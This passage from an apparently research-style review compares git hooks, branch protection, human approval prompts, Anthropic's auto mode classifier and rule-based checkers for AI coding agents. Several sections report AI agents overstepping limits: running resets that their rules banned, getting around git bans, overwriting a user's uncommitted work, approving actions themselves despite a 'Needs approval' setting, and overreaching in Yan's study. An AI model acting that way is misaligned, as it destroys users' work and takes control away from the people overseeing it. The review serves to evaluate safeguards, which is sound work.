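- commands that discard every edit in the current directory

After a refusal, the agent gets a message saying that it has no authority to run the command. AI Hero calls the patterns "safe by default" and lets users remove any they don't want. Glama's *Claude Code Git Protection Hooks* describes a hook that always refuses a hard reset by an agent, whatever the project.

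Both hooks ignore the state of the repository. They block a hard reset even when no changes would be lost, and AI Hero's hook also blocks publishing a new branch that only the user works on. This is a minor inconvenience if the user is present and can run the command by hand, but it stops an agent that works overnight from delivering its result.

Soldani recommends that a push always be a separate step that a person approves, never part of an agent's plan. He warns that a hook that commits and pushes automatically can publish secrets, broken work or the wrong branch.

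A softer option is an ask rule for pushes. Anthropic cautions that such a rule matches only commands that begin in the expected way. For a firmer check, it suggests a hook that inspects the command's full text.

skills.sh's *git-guardrails-claude-code* (2026) lists about 550,000 installs of AI Hero's hook since February 2026. That shows demand, but there seems to be no published measurement of how many losses the hook prevents or how much legitimate work it blocks.

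Agents don't always follow written instructions, which suggests why people want a hook. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) includes a prompt that tells an agent to get confirmation before force-pushes and hard resets, and to investigate unfamiliar changes because they may be the user's unfinished work. This is good advice that a text pattern couldn't express, but it works only if the agent follows it. *OctoBench* (2026), a test of how agents handle instructions from several sources, describes two models that broke a similar rule. The developer's instructions banned destructive git commands, but when the user asked for a reset, both models took some precautions and then ran it.

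Either hook would have refused the reset, but it is less clear whether that would have helped the user. One of the models, Doubao-Seed-1.8, had first set the uncommitted changes aside with `git stash`, which makes a reset much less dangerous. A hook that checks only for the reset would not account for the stash. However, the same model then recommended a command that deletes untracked files.

A hook is also a denylist, so it has a denylist's usual gaps. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) mentions reports of agents that got around a ban on git.

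Beno gives a model git rules written as short descriptions, and the model returns a probability that an action fits each one. Five of the 23 rules in the main test concern git: force-pushing or deleting a branch or tag, discarding local changes, rewriting history, committing files that hold credentials, and changing remotes or git's own hooks. Adding examples and counterexamples to the rules raised one model's detection rate from 89.3 to 98.2 percent and cut the share of harmless actions it interrupted from 30.6 to 4.8 percent.

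Those rates cover all 23 rules. The git rules account for only 196 of the 1,610 violations in the test, so the rates for git alone could be quite different. Beno also works for Agent Approve, which is building a product around such rules.

### Limits at the hosting service

A check on the user's machine has to recognize a push from the text of the command. The hosting service, such as GitHub, receives the push itself and can compare the branch before and after. An administrator can make a branch *protected*, which typically means the service rejects force-pushes and deletions and accepts changes only through a reviewed pull request. The service applies these limits however the command was written, including when an alias or script runs it.

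Branch protection matters more now than when auto mode launched. In March, Anthropic's default rules, which Willison quoted, blocked pushes to a project's main branch because they skip pull request review. According to Anthropic, a later version allowed routine pushes to the main branch, as well as pushes to the working branch and to branches the agent had created. The current rules allow ordinary pushes to any branch of the repository, but the classifier still judges pushes to branches with names like `production`. Anthropic notes that the remote's branch protection still applies, but if a team hasn't set any up, an agent in auto mode can push unreviewed code to the main branch.

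Branch protection on the Git host covers only the branches that somebody chose to protect, and the "old branches" in Anthropic's incident may well have been unprotected. Many teams also allow force-pushes to pull-request branches, since developers often combine commits there before a merge. Branch protection doesn't stop the agent from pushing private code to a different repository or destroying uncommitted work on a laptop.

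The agent usually pushes with the user's own credentials. If the user is an administrator, the agent may be able to bypass the protection or turn it off. Giving the agent a separate account with fewer rights avoids this.

### What git can restore

Git can often undo a mistake with committed work, because deleting a branch removes its name but not its commits. *Code Isn't Memory* (2026) tested agents on bugs that already had known fixes, and deleted the branch names that led to those fixes so that the agents wouldn't find them. Anyone who had the commits' identifiers could still reach them until the researchers made git delete everything that no branch used. Git normally does this cleanup only after a delay, often of weeks.

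| What was lost | Can git bring it back? |
|---|---|
| Local commits dropped by a reset or a deleted branch | Usually, until git cleans up |
| Commits removed from a remote by a force-push or a deleted branch | Often, if somebody's local copy still has them |
| Staged changes that nobody committed | Sometimes, since git has stored the contents |
| Other edits to tracked files | No |
| Untracked and ignored files | No |
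| The privacy of code or passwords pushed to a public place | No |

By this measure, Anthropic may be overstating the damage when it calls the remote branch deletion irreversible. A team could often rebuild the branches from its members' machines once somebody noticed they were gone.

AI Hero warns that one hard reset or force-push can wipe out weeks of work. This is most likely when the work was never committed. Zhong and colleagues collected reports of damaged files. Of the cases with a known outcome, 31 percent were easy to repair, for example by restoring files from git, 29 percent took substantial effort, 17 percent ended in partial loss, such as of uncommitted work, and 23 percent ended in total loss. Committing before an agent starts a task therefore protects against many of its mistakes, whichever kind of check is in use. However, git keeps its history in an ordinary directory, which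 an agent may be able to delete.

In an unverified post on OpenAI's forum, *Codex overwrote months of my local project work*, a user reports that Codex replaced local code with an older version from the repository. The user had no commits or backup of the work and found nothing useful in git's reflog, stashes or dangling objects, or in the editor's history. The user had relied on a setting that was supposed to make Codex ask before unsafe actions.

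Git also doesn't record changes to databases, outside services or published packages, as Soldani points out. And if an agent pushes a password to a public repository, the owner has to replace the password even if the commit is removed, because someone may already have copied it.

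## Direct comparisons of people, rules and models

Separate studies of people and classifiers don't show which is the better check if they test different actions. A few studies have tested more than one kind of check on the same actions or tasks. The largest compares people with auto mode. Anthropic published it in August 2026, in the article announcing auto mode as the default.

### One dangerous command among ordinary prompts

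Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. They answered permission prompts while working in a test environment. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the research company recorded the tester's answer. Only the text of the prompt changed, so nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.

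The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a person approved, while people refused 6 that auto mode allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
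| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both a person and auto mode to approve every command would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 percent. That is only six more than auto mode alone, and someone would have had to answer a prompt for every action.

A second check helps most when it catches what the first one misses, but the testers refused only 5.2 percent of the commands that auto mode allowed, compared with 14.6 percent of those it blocked. The commands that got past the classifier were apparently harder for people to recognize too.

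The pair does much worse if the person can overrule the classifier. If the testers could have overruled every block, and had answered as they did in the study, only 137 commands would have stayed blocked. A notice that the classifier has blocked a command should make people more careful than an ordinary prompt does, but this experiment didn't test that.

Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used. If many testers saw the same ones, the 116 misses could come from a few commands that auto mode got wrong each time. The 89 percent would then be much less certain than if it came from 1,053 different commands.

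### Fewer refusals after 50 prompts

People refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's refusal rate stayed about the same, which fits Chen and Lin's point that approval fatigue doesn't affect models.

The decline looks like approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures compare different testers, not the same people as they got tired. Anthropic doesn't say whether it timed the swap at random. If it didn't, the group with more than 50 earlier prompts may include more of the people who click through quickly.

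Fatigue during the session also explains only a small part of the result. If the testers had kept refusing 17 percent of dangerous commands throughout, they would still have approved about five of every six. They may have already had a habit of approving, failed to recognize the danger, or seen no reason to care about a test environment.

In ordinary use, nearly all the actions people are asked to approve are harmless, and they refuse about 3 percent overall. Late in a session, the testers refused 5 percent of harmful commands, which is not much higher. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, but if they did so about as often as ordinary users do, they could hardly tell harmful commands from harmless ones by that point.

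### Would developers do better on their own code?

The testers had no code of their own to lose. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 30.8 percent of practitioners said they were more careful at work than on personal projects, and three interviewees said they paid less attention in a controlled environment. A developer whose own files are at risk would probably refuse more than 13.6 percent. However, people who know they are in a study may be more careful than usual.

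It isn't clear how many of the testers could judge a shell command. Anthropic describes them as professional testers in its text, but as "paid developers" in the caption of its chart, which Willison quotes.

The study also removed the main advantage of asking users, which is that they know what they meant. The swapped command was plainly dangerous and unrelated to anything the tester wanted. Ji and colleagues found that auto mode has much more trouble with vague requests. The person who wrote such a request might judge the action better than the classifier, or might approve it anyway.

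The comparison covers only misses and gives no false-alarm rate for either side. Auto mode is unlikely to have missed less just by blocking everything, because its published false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic is low, but that rate comes from a different test.

Anthropic paid for the study and sells the product that came out ahead. Willison finds it easy to believe that people who must constantly approve actions won't do so safely. But he points out that auto mode still let through 11 percent, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results, especially those on prompt injection. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. A person who reviews a few important changes may do better than one who answers 50 routine prompts first, but the study didn't test this.

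### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. It started with sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model then graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. One scale measured how serious the harm was:

- 0 is a reversible action in the local workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file.
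- 7 is serious damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database.
- 10 is irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code.

The other scale measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

Among flagged sessions, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode contained harm of severity level 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Anthropic found a gap at every severity level it tested. Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions, so readers can't calculate a margin of error.

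Both figures are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions of each kind, and the safety systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 300 auto mode sessions. The published percentages would then mean about 6 harmful manual sessions and 7 harmful auto mode sessions, so auto mode would be no safer. Auto mode sessions could be flagged more often if a blocked attempt were enough to flag a session, because that would add sessions in which nothing went wrong. If the systems flagged both kinds equally often, the percentages would be a fair guide to the difference.

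Users also chose when to use auto mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about its customers, describes an engineer at Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each call by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. Such work can easily cause level 7 harm, which a small project on a laptop usually can't. Manual sessions may therefore have caused more serious harm because the work was riskier, even if the reviewers were careful.

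Other differences could favor manual approval. Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave their agents more autonomy also approved more actions without close review, so careful people may have been more likely to keep permission prompts on. Auto mode sessions can also run for hours, which leaves many more chances for something to go wrong. One session at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m.

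The sessions probably also differed in their written rules. According to Vorwerck, engineers at Nuro deny the most dangerous commands outright and leave the rest to the classifier. The comparison is therefore between two whole setups. In a manual session, a broad allow rule may have let a harmful command run without a prompt, so a harmful session doesn't prove that somebody approved the harmful action.

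Grading errors could distort the result in either direction. If the grading model wrongly found serious harm in 2 percent of the harmless sessions in both groups, the true rates would be about 4.4 and 0.4 percent, and the published figures would understate auto mode's advantage.

But the grading model may also make the same mistakes as the classifier. In March, auto mode's main weakness was that it treated a related request as permission for an action. The grading model made nearly the same judgment when it rated how explicitly the user had asked for an action. If it made the same mistake, some harmful actions that the classifier had wrongly allowed would count as requested and be left out of the 2.4 percent. Anthropic doesn't name the grading model or report that people checked its grades.

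### Prompts, model review and standing rules

Yan's August 2026 experiment included rules that people wrote for themselves. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed the same 18 actions to everyone. The day's goals required 11 of them. The other 7 were overreach, actions that went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget or posting publicly that the user was away.

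Each participant used one of three designs. The first prompted the participant for every action. In the second, a model approved some actions and sent the rest to the participant. In the third, participants first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

| | Prompt for every action | Model review | Standing rules |
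|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on permissions | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

Standing rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than prompting for every action did (95 percent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than model review, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

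The rules failed mostly because participants left the decision to a prompt, choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. As a result, 199 of the 245 overreach actions in this group led to a prompt, and participants approved 133 of those. Only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. For private information, "never" would have blocked two overreach actions without blocking any required one, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask".

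People with standing rules approved 66.8 percent of their overreach prompts, compared with 40.3 percent in the group that got a prompt for everything. Part of this gap is an artifact, because people who firmly opposed a type of action could choose "never" and then saw no prompts for it. But even with the automatic decisions included, 60.4 percent of the overreach actions in the standing-rules group went ahead. Perhaps people felt their rules already protected them, but Yan's experiment can't show the reason.

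The model sent all seven overreach actions to the person for approval, along with three of the 11 required actions. People approved 46.1 percent of the overreach prompts. This group saw 10 prompts instead of 18, but still blocked slightly less overreach than the group without a model's help.

When the user has the final say, as in the calculation with Anthropic's testers, a model that flags a dangerous action protects them only if they then refuse it. Claude Code's auto mode normally blocks the action without asking, so the user's carelessness matters less unless auto mode hands the decision back to them.

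Yan's results need several qualifications:

- The assignment to groups was only partly random. Yan first assigned people at random, then recruited more for the standing-rules group alone. Of its 35 members, 16 came from the random stage. With only the randomly assigned people, the group's disadvantage was slightly larger, at 25.0 points against full prompting and 19.0 against model review.
- The assistant did everyday tasks, not coding. Participants read descriptions in plain English and never had to interpret a shell command.
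- Approving overreach wasn't always a mistake. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which most people in every group approved and many real users might welcome.
- The model judged each action once, in advance, and every participant in its group got the same decisions. Seven correct decisions say little about how often such a model would miss something.

In Yan's study, people who got a prompt for every action stopped 59.6 percent of the overreach. People with the plainest prompt in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues refused 45 percent of unsafe actions, and Anthropic's testers refused 13.6 percent of dangerous commands. Unsafe or unwanted actions made up more than a third of the actions in Yan's study and half in Hossain's, while Anthropic's testers saw only one per session. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but people may do much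 better when they have reason to expect trouble.

### A rule-based checker against auto mode

Wu, Chen and colleagues come closest to comparing fixed rules with a classifier on developer tasks. They tested auto mode and also CARE, a checker that applies fixed rules to a command's syntax, the paths it names and where its files came from. CARE sends cases its rules can't settle to a model, but at least 95 percent of its decisions took a hundredth of a second or less, which is too fast for a model. CARE was therefore almost entirely rule-based.

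| | No check | CARE | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| SABER tasks that ended in harm | 19.7% | 15.0% | 14.8% |
| Tasks with hidden damage that ended in harm | 71.6% | 69.6% | 62.7% |
| Matching harmless tasks blocked | Not applicable | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| Cost of the check per SABER task | None | Almost nothing | Up to $0.055 |

On SABER, the broader benchmark, the rules and the classifier did equally well. Neither did much to prevent hidden damage. CARE blocked the harmful command in 2.0 percent of those tasks and auto mode in 3.9 percent, and each blocked the same command just as often in the harmless versions. Auto mode's lower rate of harm in these tasks must therefore come mostly from something other than its blocks, such as the different harness it ran in.

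Wu, Chen and colleagues ran auto mode with an OpenAI model, so the comparison doesn't show that rules are as good as Anthropic's classifier. CARE is also far more elaborate than the short, incomplete lists that Chen and Lin found on GitHub, so the comparison doesn't show that an ordinary denylist would do as well.

The study had no human participants. People would probably also have struggled with the hidden-damage tasks, because the request and the command are identical in the dangerous and harmless versions. They would have had to read the script to tell the versions apart, and some of the tools were compiled programs with no source code to read.

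### Mixed designs

People, rules and models can also share one decision. Michael and Roesner sort the 21 permission systems in their survey by how users state what they want, how the system turns that into a policy, and how it enforces the policy. A person, a fixed rule or a model can carry out each step.

Some of the systems use a model to predict a policy from the user's request, whereas users fill in structured rules in Progent and can write a program in AgentSpec. Twelve systems enforce the policy with ordinary code or by asking the user, so no model decides whether an action breaks it. A harness could therefore use a model to write a narrow rule for the task and then enforce it with ordinary code. Neither Anthropic nor Yan tested this combination.

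Users also need a way to correct a bad rule. Only 6 of the 21 systems clearly let them change or revoke a permission later. Two others learn from users' answers but don't let them prevent or undo this learning. Yan suggests that after repeated approvals, a system could propose a narrow rule, such as allowing messages to one recipient, and let the user confirm it. This confirmation matters because, as Salerno and colleagues warn, repeated approvals may only reflect fatigue.

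The commercial agents make it easier to change a permission, but users can't always tell from a setting's name whether they or the model will decide. When Michael and Roesner set the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", it sometimes approved an action itself. In one case it created an email draft without asking, and said it had inferred permission from the request. Researchers studying such a product could mistake some of the model's decisions for the user's.

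Michael and Roesner compare designs without comparing how many harmful actions each one stops. *Janus*, a project listed by the UW Security and Privacy Research Lab, evaluates six designs for a permission assistant. According to Yan, that evaluation used simulated users, so it doesn't show how real people would behave.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies gives lists, permission prompts and a classifier the same developer tasks:

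| Study | Fixed rules | People | Model | Developer tasks | Harmless actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not reported |
| Anthropic's flagged sessions | Not separated | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not reported |
| Yan | Written by participants | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Wu, Chen and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic could fill part of this gap without hiring anyone, by running a sample of real denylists and allowlists on the commands its 1,053 testers saw, which it already has. People write denylists to block plainly dangerous commands, so even a short list might have caught more of them than the testers did. Anthropic would also need to run the lists on the sessions' harmless commands to measure how often they interrupt legitimate work.

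A fuller study would randomly assign each developer to one kind of check while they work on projects they care about. Dangerous commands would have to be rare, and whether some of them count as dangerous should depend on what the developer meant by the request. The researchers would also need to record what happens after a block, including whether the developer approves the command anyway and whether the agent finds another way to do the same damage.
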